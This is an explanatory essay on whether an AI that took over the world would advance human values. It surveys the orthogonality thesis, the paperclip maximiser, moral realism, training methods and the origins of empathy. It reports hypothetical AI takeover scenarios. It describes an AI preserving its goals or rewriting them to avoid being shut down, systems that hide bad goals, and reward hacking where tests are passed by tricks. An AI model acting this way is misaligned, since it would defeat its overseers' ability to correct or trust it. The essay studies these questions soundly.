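# Rogue AI values and human values: why an AI that took over would not advance human preferences by default, and whose values should count

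## What does it mean to say a rogue AI would not advance human values?

A rogue AI, or takeover AI, is an artificial intelligence that has gained decisive control over the world against the wishes of the people who built it. No such system exists, but philosophers and computer scientists have argued for more than twenty years about what one would do. Many of them think it would pursue its own goals, which would not be human goals unless somebody had put them there. Brian Tomasik, an essayist whose first moral concern is to prevent suffering, takes this view in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014). He writes that people are likely to have different values from the AI, and that the AI "would not by default advance our values without being programmed to do so".

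Tomasik makes this claim midway through a longer argument that begins on the AI's side. Films cast the rebellious machine as the villain, and he suspects this plays on the same tribal instinct that makes people resent foreigners for taking their jobs. To the AI, at least in a poetic sense, its own project is the most important thing in the world. He imagines what might follow if it eliminated humanity: simulated scientists running laboratories, digital engineers planning the settlement of the solar system, and proofs of beautiful theorems. By comparison, humans would be like the ants that builders crush when they put up an art gallery. He answers the objection that such a machine would feel nothing by saying that it looks chauvinistic to deny morally relevant consciousness to an agent with far more general intelligence than one's own.

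Tomasik then argues that caring about the AI for its own sake does not make its takeover a good idea, because its values would probably differ from ours. He acknowledges that this could bring back the charge of chauvinism, since favouring one set of values may seem as prejudiced as favouring one kind of mind. He replies that someone who cares no more about some values than about others has no reason to prefer any outcome to any other. He adds that one could instead give equal weight to the values of every agent that actually exists, and so be neutral between humans and the AI while still preferring either to some arbitrary outcome. The remaining option is to judge by the values of a particular agent, and Tomasik uses his own.

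Tomasik's claim is compatible with a takeover being no worse by some human values. He writes that a rogue AI's values are "likely" to differ from human ones, and elsewhere that it "would not necessarily" respect human values, which leaves room for some overlap. An AI that needs to understand physics will do a great deal of it, and a person who prizes knowledge might find much to admire in the result. People also value many different things, and Tomasik's list includes their own lives, their children, art, religious devotion and humour. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, prizes complex challenges and, on Tomasik's account, worries that many rogue AIs would spend most of their computing power on routine operations he would find boring. Tomasik also cites a commenter's reply that people spend a lot of time and money on sex, which is fairly repetitive too. Tomasik's own priority is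 reducing suffering, and he leaves open whether a rogue AI would cause more of it than a future under human control.

### What counts as rogue

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and pioneer of deep learning, uses a broader definition. His paper *How Rogue AIs may Arise* defines a potentially rogue AI as an autonomous system that could behave in ways catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humans. The system need not have taken control of anything, and its builders may even have wanted the harm. Bengio's simplest case is a genocidal person who builds an AI to kill people. Under the narrower definition, that AI is not rogue as long as it obeys. The distinction matters to the argument because an obedient weapon serves somebody's human values, however horrible, while Tomasik's claim is about an AI that serves its own.

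Bengio also ties the term to values. He argues that a superintelligent AI, one smarter than all humans, is potentially rogue if it is autonomous and goal-directed and its goals do not strictly include the well-being of humanity and the biosphere. Defining a rogue AI by control and disobedience leaves open whether it shares human values. An AI might conceivably overthrow its builders because it judged them bad stewards, and then run the world much as most people would wish. That may be improbable, but the definition has to allow for it. Otherwise the claim that rogue AIs lack human values is true by stipulation and therefore uninformative.

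Policy documents more often use the term "loss of control". The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, as quoted in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), applies the term to scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that such scenarios can be accidental or intentional, and that people could cause one by deliberately releasing highly agentic systems. A rogue AI is an extreme case because it also controls nearly everything else.

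An AI could take over without a sudden coup. Tomasik expects AI to change society gradually, and thinks that machines could become trading partners, put people out of business by being more productive, gain political influence and end up in charge. He prefers the terms "controlled" and "uncontrolled" AI because, as he explains in a footnote, "friendly AI" raises the question of whom the AI is friendly to, and "aligned AI" suggests that there is a morally correct target. He accepts that "controlled" AI includes AIs controlled by evil humans.

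### Values and the paperclip maximiser

An agent's values are the things it pursues or prefers for their own sake rather than as a means. Most people want money as a means and their children's happiness for its own sake. Theorists often represent values by a utility function, a rule *u* that gives each outcome a number, so that *u*(A) is greater than *u*(B) exactly when the agent prefers A to B. When the agent is unsure what an action will lead to, it multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by that outcome's probability, adds up the products, and picks the action with the highest total.

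The standard illustration is the paperclip maximiser, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom described in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). It is a superintelligence whose only goal is to manufacture as many paperclips as possible, and it resists every attempt to change that goal. Bostrom supposes that it would turn first the earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. Its utility function is the number of paperclips. Suppose that in outcome A ten billion people flourish among a million paperclips, and in outcome B everyone is dead and there are a million and one. Then *u*(B) − *u*(A) = 1, and the machine prefers B. The function gives people no weight, positive or negative, so the machine would keep them alive for as long as doing so raised the number of paperclips.

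Bostrom's paperclip maximiser shows that a mind with no human concerns is conceivable. He later adds machines that only want to count the grains of sand on Boracay or calculate digits of pi, and remarks that an artificial mind need not care at all about food, injury, offspring or reputation. How likely anyone is to build such a mind is a separate question. Tomasik calls the paperclip maximiser "almost certainly too simplistic and perhaps misguided", because it is far from obvious that a real rogue AI would be a unified agent with one precisely specified utility function. He still uses the example because he has no more realistic scenario, but others who cite it tend to omit his warning.

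*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes the complaint further. It treats the paperclip maximiser as a stereotype, and suggests that this stereotype leads people to assume without much argument that an AI will have alien or random preferences unless someone makes extraordinary efforts to prevent it. The evidence offered for this influence is a Twitter poll, which is weak support. The complaint still has some merit, because the paperclip maximiser's goal is simple and dull as well as foreign to humans, and Tomasik's claim requires only that the goal be foreign. A rogue AI could have competing drives as messy as any person's, and produce a varied future, without advancing anything that people care about.

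### What "by default" adds

"By default" means without a deliberate and successful effort to give the AI human values. In that case, people should expect the AI to be indifferent to those values. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (2016) illustrates this with a goal that somebody might really set. A company that sells spam filters builds a superintelligent AI whose only goal is to minimise spam. The AI considers reasoning with the spammers, sees that this would fail, and concludes that the safest course is to take over the planet and kill everything that might trick its filter. It may understand that people object on moral grounds, but it bases all its decisions on the amount of spam.

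The word "successful" in the definition matters because people can try to direct an AI towards good ends and fail. Bostrom describes a well-meaning team of programmers who create a paperclip maximiser by making a big mistake in the design of its goal system. He also considers a subtler failure, a world that people would now judge desirable but that has irreversibly lost something essential to human flourishing. Bengio imagines people asking an AI to fix the climate, and the AI designing a virus that decimates humanity because the instructions were not clear enough about what counted as harm.

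If "by default" means that nobody succeeded in giving the AI human values, then the claim that it will lack them by default has content only because it might acquire them some other way. The literature seldom mentions that the claim would otherwise seem empty. A clever enough AI might reason its way to human values, though this contradicts the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. It might also absorb them from what humans have written, or end up with values so close to ours that the difference hardly mattered. Tomasik's sentence amounts to a prediction that nothing like this will happen, and whether that prediction is reasonable depends on how AI systems come to have goals.

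### Whether the AI matters, and whether its goals do

Tomasik can sympathise with the AI and still not want it to win, because an AI can be a moral patient even if the things it wants are not worth bringing about. A moral patient is a being whose welfare or interests count morally for its own sake.

According to *Moral Status*, a text from Cambridge University Press, a being has moral status if and only if moral agents have obligations about how they treat it, and have those obligations for its sake. If dogs had no moral status, kicking one would be wrong only because of its effect on somebody else, such as the owner. This definition does not depend on whether the being's goals are good. Suppose a paperclip maximiser suffers when people melt down its paperclips. Then it would be wrong to torment it for fun, and there may be some reason to let it keep a few, but it does not follow that the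 galaxy should be made of paperclips. Similarly, a hospital owes a patient care whether or not the doctors share his politics. Conversely, a machine that feels nothing might have the eradication of malaria as its only goal. The goal would be excellent, but nobody would owe the machine anything.

Whether an AI's goals are worth achieving is not completely separate from whether the AI itself matters morally. On many accounts of welfare, getting what it wants is good for an agent. On these accounts, if an AI matters morally, its success has some value even when what it wants is worthless to everyone else. How much its satisfaction should weigh against the frustration of billions of people depends on whose values count and for how much. *Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, draws a similar distinction between an AI's moral desirability and its moral patienthood,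 and credits the AI researcher Paul Christiano with the warning that the relation between them is complex and subtle.

The two questions also have different practical consequences. *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom and Yudkowsky) discusses the moral status of machines separately from how to keep them from harming people. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2024) argue that acceptable AI development should avoid both creating unaligned systems that threaten humanity and mistreating systems that merit moral consideration. They argue that avoiding both will be extremely hard if developers create systems that merit such consideration. If they are right, evidence that an AI is conscious would make a potential rogue AI harder to handle, but it would give no reason to welcome a takeover.

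### What "programmed" means for a trained system

A large language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots and software agents, is a network of many billions of adjustable numbers. Developers set these numbers by training, and no line in the network states what the system is for. This is less direct than writing down a goal, which is what Tomasik's talk of programming an AI to advance our values naturally suggested. Bostrom had likewise expected designers to specify a superintelligence's original motivations.

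The first stage is pretraining. The network is given text, most of it written by people, and predicts the next word or piece of a word by assigning each candidate a probability. An algorithm then changes all the network's numbers slightly so that the piece that came next would have had a higher probability, and repeats this over an enormous quantity of text. To predict well, the network has to learn grammar and facts, and also how people argue, console and deceive each other. The trained network is a model of many authors, so it can continue a sermon or a ransom note about equally well, and it has no obvious goal of its own.

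The refinement of models after this initial training is called post-training, which heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news report on the international assessment, describes as an increasing focus of work on capabilities. Developers usually begin by collecting conversations in which the assistant answers as they would like it to, and fine-tuning the network to predict those answers. Next, people compare two answers to the same request and choose the better one. A second network learns to predict their choices, and the developers adjust the first network so that its answers score well with the second.

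Reinforcement learning on tasks trains a system without model answers. The system attempts something a computer can check, such as a mathematical problem or code that has to pass certain tests, and receives a reward when it succeeds. The algorithm makes whatever the system did on the way to a reward more likely in future. The reward depends only on the check, so a method that passes the tests by a trick receives the same reward as one that solves the problem, unless the developers have thought to look for the trick.

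Some developers also write down the character they intend the system to have, as Anthropic does in its constitution and OpenAI does in its Model Spec. These documents are ordinary prose and do not run like programs. They affect the system when developers train the network on them, or when people or other AI models use them to write examples and grade answers. Developers and users can also put instructions in the prompt, the text the system reads before it replies. A prompt changes what the system does on that occasion without changing the network's numbers.

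For a system made in this way, "programmed to advance our values" has to mean that training left it with those values. Developers choose the texts, examples, raters and tests, and at nearly every step they select for the system's outputs. They have to infer what the system pursues for its own sake, if it pursues anything. Training also changes what "default" means for present systems. Their developers deliberately try to give them human values and start from a network trained on a large amount of human writing, so the default is no longer a mind drawn at random from all possible minds.

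## Would a sufficiently intelligent AI reason its way to human values?

If enough intelligence led every thinker to the same moral conclusions, an AI could come to share human values without anyone instilling them. Some everyday evidence supports this idea. The philosopher Leonard Dung's *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?* (2024) cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great twentieth-century scientists supported Nazi Germany, with Werner Heisenberg perhaps the most striking exception. Stuart Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013) gives more mixed examples. It describes Darwin as humanitarian, Newton as vindictive and Wernher von Braun as amoral, and its examples of evil behaviour include the physicist Philipp Lenard and Shirō Ishii, who ran Japan's wartime research on biological weapons. Both sets of examples are weak evidence about machines,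 since all these scientists were human and started with human emotions.

### The orthogonality thesis

The usual argument against expecting a sufficiently intelligent AI to reason its way to human values is the orthogonality thesis. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) states that an agent could in principle have almost any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it was. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom allows a few weak constraints. A very simple system might lack the memory for complicated motivations, and a highly intelligent agent that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

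Armstrong concedes that the thesis is false if taken literally. He defends a restricted form, in which highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goals, as long as the goals are of feasible complexity and do not refer to the agent's own intelligence. The complexity condition excludes, for example, a goal so elaborate that the agent needs twenty years each time it checks what the goal is. For AIs that people could actually build, he argues only that high intelligence constrains their possible final goals extremely little.

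Both philosophers are arguing about what is possible. *A Tale of 2.5 Orthogonality Theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the fair complaint that the name "orthogonality thesis" encourages a stronger reading, because many people take "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated", which would make AI alignment look extremely unlikely. The thesis implies only that we can't infer that an AI is moral from the fact that it is very intelligent. Tomasik claims that a rogue AI's values would *probably* differ from ours, and for that he needs evidence about how people build such systems.

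The thesis draws on a view of the mind that goes back to the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who held that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act and that a desire is also needed. Believing that the soup is scalding makes a person wait only if she would rather not burn her tongue. If Hume was right, an AI that learns more will acquire new beliefs and better methods, but its final goals can stay the same. Bostrom thinks the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong. An agent might have standing desires strong enough to override any motivation that came from its beliefs. It might be extremely intelligent but never form the particular beliefs that motivate. Or its design might be so alien that it had nothing corresponding to beliefs and desires.

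### One planner, two goals

Suppose an AI manages the marshes around a town where mosquitoes spread malaria, and always takes the action with the highest expected utility. It has three options:

- Draining the marsh has a 90% chance of leaving 20 cases of malaria next year and a 10% chance of leaving 200, so the expected number is 38.
- Doing nothing will leave 300 cases.
- Breaching the dyke and flooding the fields has an 80% chance of causing 700 cases and a 20% chance of causing 300, so the expected number is 620.

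If the planner's utility function is *u*(*x*) = −*x*, where *x* is the number of cases, the three totals are −38, −300 and −620, and the AI drains the marsh. If the function is *u*(*x*) = *x* and nothing else changes, the totals are 38, 300 and 620, and the AI breaches the dyke. The AI uses the same predictions and arithmetic both times, and each plan is the best one available for its goal.

More intelligence would not make the two AIs choose the same plan. Suppose each improves its model of mosquitoes and learns that a flood would probably wash the larvae out to sea. Breaching the dyke now has an 80% chance of leaving 50 cases and a 20% chance of leaving 300, so the expected number falls to 100. The AI that wants fewer cases still drains the marsh. The AI that wants more cases gives up on the flood and does nothing, since that now has the highest expected number, 300. Its better understanding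 of mosquitoes leaves the town worse off, because the flood would have led to only 100 expected cases.

For an AI designed like this, Armstrong says, the thesis is trivially true, because its designers can give it any utility function they like. Neural networks and people have no separate component where a utility function can be inserted. One of his arguments for these harder cases uses an oracle, a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about the consequences of actions. If the oracle is connected to an AI of merely human ability with some goal G, the AI can ask it what each possible action would lead to and choose the one that serves G best. The pair then amounts to a superintelligence with goal G. Anyone who thinks that all superintelligences would be moral therefore has to think that nobody could build an oracle, which is awkward because any superintelligence must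 be able to predict the consequences of its own actions. A critic might answer that the oracle would refuse to help with an immoral goal, but would then have to explain why nobody could build one that answers regardless of the goal.

### Why an agent would keep the goals it has

An intelligent AI could presumably think about its own goals, but whether it would then change them depends on the standard it used to judge them. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, imagines a paperclip maximiser wondering whether it ought to preserve ecosystems instead. To decide, it needs a criterion for comparing the two goals. Its goal is still to make paperclips, so it judges by the number of paperclips, and by that criterion switching is nearly always a mistake. An agent is more likely to achieve its present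 final goals if it still has them later, so it has a reason to protect them. Bostrom calls the resulting tendency goal-content integrity. People reason the same way about what they love. A mother would refuse a pill that would make her indifferent to her children, even if it would also make her blissfully content.

The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a supreme intelligence could not look beyond paperclips and see that ecosystems matter more. Häggström replied that an AI that did this would never have been a pure paperclip maximiser, because its real goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier. He later admitted that this reply is somewhat circular. It assumes that an intelligent agent can have a stable final goal such as maximising paperclips, which is part of what his opponents dispute.

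An AI can sometimes best serve its goal by giving it up. In another of Häggström's cases, a more powerful AI captures the paperclip maximiser and orders it to adopt ecosystem preservation as its new goal. If the maximiser refuses, its captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip it comes across. If it obeys, the captor will build and maintain a mountain-sized heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips. The maximiser rewrites its goal because obeying will result in more paperclips.

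Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, imagine a paperclip maximiser that reaches human-level intelligence and realises that its programmers will probably turn it off. It considers promising to look after them, but it would have no reason to keep the promise once it was safe, and the programmers would probably know that. So it instead changes its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and to what its programmers want. Later it divides the weight equally between paperclips, what the programmers want and the flourishing of humanity, and makes its code easier to read so that people can check it. As a result, it no longer wants to turn everyone into paperclips when it becomes strong enough to do so.

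A paperclip maximiser would agree to this if it expected the change to produce more paperclips, because it would judge the change by its original goal. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that if it keeps that goal it has a 10% chance of surviving to make 1,000 paperclips, for an expected total of 100. If it changes its goal, it is certain to survive but spends half its resources on people, so it makes 500.

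Miller and colleagues use such cases to separate two versions of the orthogonality thesis. On the strong version, more or less any level of intelligence is compatible with more or less any final goal in *every* environment. On the weak version, for each such pair there is *some* environment in which they are compatible. In a world with suspicious programmers, a clever enough paperclip maximiser does not remain one, so the story is a counterexample to the strong version but not to the weak version.

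The story offers limited comfort about a rogue AI. Miller and colleagues expect an AI to change its goals in this way only if the change serves its old goals, if it cares how others will treat it, and if those others can at least partly observe its utility function. An AI that is by far the most powerful agent around, as a rogue AI would be after its takeover, has no need to please anyone, and they accept that the full thesis applies to it. A change it made before the takeover might still bind it, but people would have wanted to verify the change. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) notes that even current systems are hard to interpret and that a system with bad goals may have reason to hide them. In *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, Fox and Shulman (2010) considered whether intelligence might make an AI kind because kindness was useful to it, because it had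 a lasting benevolent disposition, or because it valued human welfare for its own sake. They judged these routes insufficient or unlikely unless designers deliberately arranged for them.

### Would general intelligence include reflection on goals?

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021), the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that the standard case for AI risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. Its first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. Its second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. The claim about control assumes general intelligence, the kind humans have, but more of it. The second premise is plausible for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given end. The conclusion does not follow if the premises use different notions of intelligence, and Müller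 and Cannon think that one premise is false if they use the same notion.

Müller and Cannon's best evidence is what a game-playing program would have to do to become dangerous. A chess program knows nothing about the world beyond its board. To threaten anyone, it would have to think outside the game and notice that it needs electricity, that its opponents have intentions, and that it cannot win if somebody turns it off. Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved Go program that can think this way and conclude that killing all humans would improve its chances of winning. On the view they criticize, this program still could not conclude that some things are more important than its winning at Go. They find that limit arbitrary, since humans can step back from a game and ask whether to go on playing, and a superintelligence is supposed to exceed humans at practically everything.

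Häggström answers that the Go program could consider every thought on their list, but considering a claim doesn't mean accepting it. Greater intelligence makes an agent less likely to accept some claims, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. Whether the program should accept that killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal, depends on what utility means. If it means games won, the claim is false, because the number of games won is among the things held equal, so killing everyone has exactly zero utility. The claim could instead mean that killing everyone would lead to more violations of the Ten Commandments, or would reduce the world's balance of pleasure over suffering. The program could agree with either version without being motivated by it, because its goal is to win at Go.

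Dung similarly separates ability from motive. A superintelligence might write better ethics papers than any philosopher and be able to revise its goals, yet have no motive to revise them. But people do sometimes revise their final goals. Dung suggests that humans' true final goals may be basic drives, such as hunger, that nobody revises. This is not very convincing, since hunger strikers have starved to death for a cause. He also suggests, more plausibly, that humans and AI systems are very different, and that intelligence might be independent of final goals in machines even if it is not in people. But then whether it is independent depends on how a given machine works.

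Müller and Cannon also compare instrumental intelligence to a foot soldier, who follows orders, and general intelligence to a general, who redefines the problem as the battle changes and may choose to lose a battle to win the war. The comparison does not support their argument much, because the general's goal was to win the war throughout. Their argument is stronger for agents that have several conflicting goals and no clear ranking among them. Such an agent cannot simply consult "its present goal", and reflection could change it considerably. If trained AI systems are like this, the argument for goal preservation applies to them only loosely. Even so, an agent has to use some of its values to settle a conflict among them, so the values it ends up with will depend on its initial ones.

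### Knowledge that comes with values

Francis Heylighen, who studies complex systems, disputes the idea that intelligence and goals are separate. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) argues that because living things have to keep themselves going, evolution gave them internal substitutes for natural selection. For example, an animal that dislikes bitter tastes spits out a berry before the poison can kill it. The animal's ability to sense what it is eating developed together with its sense of what is good for it, and Heylighen thinks any intelligence able to cope with the real world needs the same combination.

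Heylighen's reason is the frame problem, the difficulty of telling what is relevant. An AI with a single utility function and no other values that tried to remove every obstacle to making paperclips would have to deal with hurricanes, termites, tree roots, sunspots, software bugs and much else. For each obstacle it would have to compare every possible remedy, and the remedies interfere with one another. Replacing wood with metal, for example, keeps out termites but lets in rust. Heylighen argues that no physically possible computer could finish the search. A large language model avoids this search by going straight to the continuations that its training has made plausible. Because people wrote the training text, those continuations reflect what people consider sensible and decent as well as what they know. Heylighen says there is zero probability that a model asked to design a system that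 maximises paperclip production would suggest using human flesh as raw material. He concludes that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to such systems.

This is a good argument against the literal paperclip maximiser, which Tomasik already thought too simple, but it gives much less support to the claim that an intelligent agent must have *human* values. A fox's knowledge of hens developed together with its values, yet this does not benefit the hens. Knowledge and values could be inseparable within every agent and still differ greatly between agents, and the orthogonality thesis is about the range of possible agents.

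Reinforcement learning illustrates the difference. Dung observes that the same training produces both a system's skill and its aim, and that developers can train a system to excel at almost any reward function if the rewards are not too rare. Some systems trained on video games have learned to collect points by going in circles forever. They learned what is relevant to the score, which was not what their designers cared about. Dung leaves open whether this flexibility extends to the broad real-world abilities that a superintelligence would need. If such abilities could come only from learning what humans have written, Heylighen's argument would be much stronger, but the AI would then get its human values from its training data rather than by moral reasoning.

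### The realist argument, premise by premise

Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or wants. It gives the hope for a self-taught moral AI its strongest form. Alien mathematicians with nothing else in common with us would presumably agree that there are infinitely many primes. If moral truths are real in the way that mathematical truths are, *Against Coercion* (2026) argues, there is a decent chance that humans and AI will align. A superintelligence would be better than any human at discovering such truths, as at everything else. Armstrong's note to a draft of *General purpose intelligence* takes aim at people who assume something like this as the default, and asks them for a positive argument. A complete one needs four premises:

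1. There is a moral truth that does not depend on what anyone thinks or wants.
2. A sufficiently intelligent AI would find it.
3. Finding it would move the AI to act on it, strongly enough to override its other goals.
4. What the moral truth recommends is what humans want.

If each premise has a 70% chance of being true given the ones before it, all four together have a chance of about 24%. Häggström, who is sceptical of moral realism, calls the combination of the first three the Moral Realism Tall Order. He had already examined realism as a challenge to the orthogonality thesis in *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (2019). He grants that if the Tall Order holds, it defeats most of his own case for goal preservation, and we could expect a paperclip maximiser to give up paperclips.

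Philosophers have not settled whether there is a moral truth. Dung cites a 2020 survey of metaethicists, philosophers who study the nature of morality, in which about 65% accepted or leaned towards realism, the view that there is such a truth, and about 26% rejected it or leaned against it. That majority is a reason to take realism seriously, but the share of specialists who favour it is not the probability that it is true.

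The evidence that a sufficiently intelligent AI would discover objective moral truths, if they exist, has grown stronger. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* cites research showing that language models have a consistently high degree of moral understanding, and objects to the assumption that a superintelligence would be morally obtuse. According to Dung, the philosopher Peter Railton uses evidence about cognitive deficits in psychopaths to suggest that learning to respond to a situation's moral features and learning to respond to its other features depend on each other. If he is right, a system that lacked moral understanding would probably be less intelligent in other ways too. But a model can show moral understanding by accurately predicting what thoughtful people would say, without discovering a truth that holds whatever people say. Bostrom adds that grasping objective moral facts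 might require some faculty that an otherwise superb planner lacks.

*Would finding it move the AI to act?* The realist needs moral internalism, the view that anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something is thereby motivated to do it. In the survey Dung quotes, about 41% of metaethicists favoured internalism and about 45% favoured the opposite view. If views on realism and internalism were independent, roughly 27% would hold both. The true share is probably lower, since Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism. Many internalists claim only that moral judgement motivates people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and an AI might be neither.

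Dung argues that even the strongest internalism would not protect us from a superintelligence. An amoralist is a person who can explain perfectly well what morality requires but feels no inclination to do it. Strong internalists accept that such people could exist, but say that an amoralist who states that "killing is wrong" is not making a genuine moral judgement. They could say the same of a superintelligence that wrote excellent moral philosophy and then turned everyone into paperclips. Denying that its conclusions were moral judgements would not prevent the deaths.

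A realist might reply that such a machine would be irrational. Kant thought that greater rationality brings both better moral insight and a stronger motive to act on it. Bostrom is willing to grant that the machine is irrational, and borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man cares about his future, except that he is indifferent to anything that will happen to him on a future Tuesday, and would choose agony on a Tuesday over mild pain on any other day. Perhaps he is irrational, but he could still be a superb planner. A rogue AI is dangerous because of its skill at planning, and a machine could have that skill without being rational in the fuller sense. *Against Coercion* predicts that an AI that was a genuine moral agent would follow objective values, but it also holds that moral agents can break moral laws, which is why they deserve praise and blame. This second claim weakens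 the realist's case, because it implies that knowing the moral law does not guarantee obeying it.

*Would humans want the result?* Suppose the first three premises hold and the moral truth is hedonistic utilitarianism, on which the right act is the one that produces the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Bostrom discusses this possibility in *Superintelligence* (2014), as Häggström recounts. The AI would have strong moral reasons to turn as much matter as it could into hedonium, the arrangement of matter that yields the most pleasure per kilogram per second. Human brains are very far from that optimum, so the AI would dismantle them for material, killing everyone without making any factual or ethical mistake. Bostrom proposes a compromise in which people keep the Milky Way as a preserve and the AI converts the other hundred billion galaxies. An AI that followed only the moral truth would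 have no reason to accept, since the preserve would contain less pleasure than hedonium in the same space.

The moral truth could also conflict with human preferences in less extreme ways. It might require rich people to give away most of what they own, or forbid nearly everything that people do to animals for food, and an AI that enforced it would frustrate a great many human preferences. Defenders of the realist route partly concede this. *Against Coercion* states that a morally motivated AI would follow the objective values whether or not its designers wanted it to. Müller and Cannon see some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, though they do not advocate this view, and say that if it were best, it would be odd to speak of a "risk". Dung agrees that people probably ought not to resist a morally good extinction. That may be so, but it is an argument that human preferences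 should give way, and it does not refute Tomasik's claim that the AI would not advance them.

Some people want the right thing to happen above all, whatever it turns out to be. An AI that acted on the moral truth would give them what they most want. But most people also want particular things, such as their children's survival, and they disagree with one another, some perhaps even after long reflection.

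### A few possible end points

Häggström, who credits the idea to Armstrong, suggests thinking of an AI's final goal as a point that may move as the AI revises it. The point could come to rest almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis is right, but only at the goal that the true morality prescribes if the Tall Order holds. On an intermediate view, there are a moderate number of resting places, each of which attracts the goals that start near it. The goal might also never settle.

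Armstrong doubts that the goals of all superintelligences would converge on a small set. Anyone who builds an AI wants it to keep the goal they chose, and will take precautions if they suspect that greater intelligence would change it. For goals to converge, nearly all of these precautions would have to fail. He also asks why goals that escape their designers' control would converge, since accidents and faulty workmanship would more naturally make them diverge. This objection is stronger for trained networks, because their developers cannot write the goals in directly.

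Pressure on AIs to converge on the same goals need not make those goals moral. Miller and colleagues describe a universe in which thousands of comparable AIs compete at the edge of survival. Each can gain a slight advantage by altering its original utility function a little to become a more persuasive ally or a more credible enemy. Eventually all the survivors have nearly the same goals, which suit them to this competition, and the AI that began as a paperclip maximiser gives paperclips only a small weight. Any concern for people that an AI started with would face the same pressure.

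Häggström thinks that if there are only a few end points, the main task for developers is to work out which are good and start the AI close enough to one of them. They would not have to specify human values exactly, because the AI would get to the end point through its own reflection. But starting values that looked close to human values might still lead to a bad end point, and Häggström does not suggest how to find out which starting values lead to which end points.

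## Does training on human text and feedback give an AI human values?

An AI that revises its goals starts from the goals it already has, so its later goals depend heavily on how it got its first ones. Humans get theirs from evolution, upbringing and culture. Tomasik expects most AIs to have less empathy than people, because some of the causes of human empathy, such as parenting, would not apply to a machine. He makes an exception for uploads, which are working copies of human brains in software. Yudkowsky has argued at length for the view that AIs would lack human empathy by default, which Tomasik covers in only a sentence.

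### Why people care about one another

In *Sympathetic Minds* (2009), Yudkowsky argues that our ancestors needed to predict one another, but a brain is far too complicated to work out from scratch. Since their brains were similar, they could predict what someone else would do by putting their own brain into roughly the same state and seeing what it did next. Yudkowsky calls this way of making predictions empathy. Sympathy is the further tendency to hurt when another person hurts. He suggests that it began with love between relatives, since a mother who winces when her children wince will help them in many different situations. It then extended to allies, since someone who shares his friends' pleasure and pain will earn favours from them and avoid making them angry. A sense of fairness plausibly grew out of the same trade in favours, as people kept track of who had returned them.

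A machine could predict people without any of this by building a separate model of a person and learning which actions produce which responses, much as someone learns the controls on an unfamiliar saw. A paperclip maximiser might smile, but only because smiling makes people more helpful.

Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares develop the point in *Human Values Are Contingent*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. An AI can't work out that stubbing a toe hurts by imagining its own toe, because it has no toes or pain nerves. They compare expecting an AI to be kind with expecting a robot arm to be full of blood because human arms are, when a motor does the job in the robot arm that blood does in ours. Kindness could also have evolved differently. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine aliens that became good at arithmetic before they lived in large groups,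 and so evolved exact instincts about who shares 50% of their ancestry and who shares 12.5%, with no general warmth towards anyone else. Soares had already argued in *Niceness is unnatural* that compassion is only one of many ways to do what it did for our ancestors.

Human values also depend on accidents of culture. Yudkowsky and Soares think part of why slavery has mostly ended is that Christians believed God had made all human beings and given them equal standing. They don't think the historical record shows that humanity would have reached the idea of equal moral worth by any path, though they would like to believe it. They would be saddened but not shocked if only 1% of alien species cared about creatures like us. They think such concern is much less likely to appear spontaneously in an AI trained to predict human text and solve artificial problems than in an alien species.

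This history is plausible, though Yudkowsky and Soares offer parts of it as a guess. In *Empathy is not in our genes*, the psychologist Cecilia Heyes (2018) disputes the assumption that people inherit the basic mechanism for catching one another's feelings. She argues that children build it through social interaction, and that new experience can redirect it and social change can break it. If she is right, human empathy is even more contingent than Yudkowsky supposes. Her view also gives a little hope that an AI might learn empathy as a child does. But a child learns to connect a crying face with a distress the child already feels, and an AI may have no such feeling to connect it with.

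*Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* proposes that a machine could acquire empathy without having human ancestors. A system that learns about the world forms general concepts, such as falling over, that apply to both itself and others. If it has learned to dislike its own falls, some of that dislike should carry over to other people's. *Against empathy-by-default* objects that similar things can still be valued separately. Tofu and feta are similar in some ways, but an adult who likes tofu doesn't like feta for that reason, because she knows they are different foods and has formed an opinion of each. The objection seems right for capable systems. If someone else's fall doesn't reduce the system's reward, then disliking it is a mistake as measured by that reward, and further training tends to remove such mistakes.

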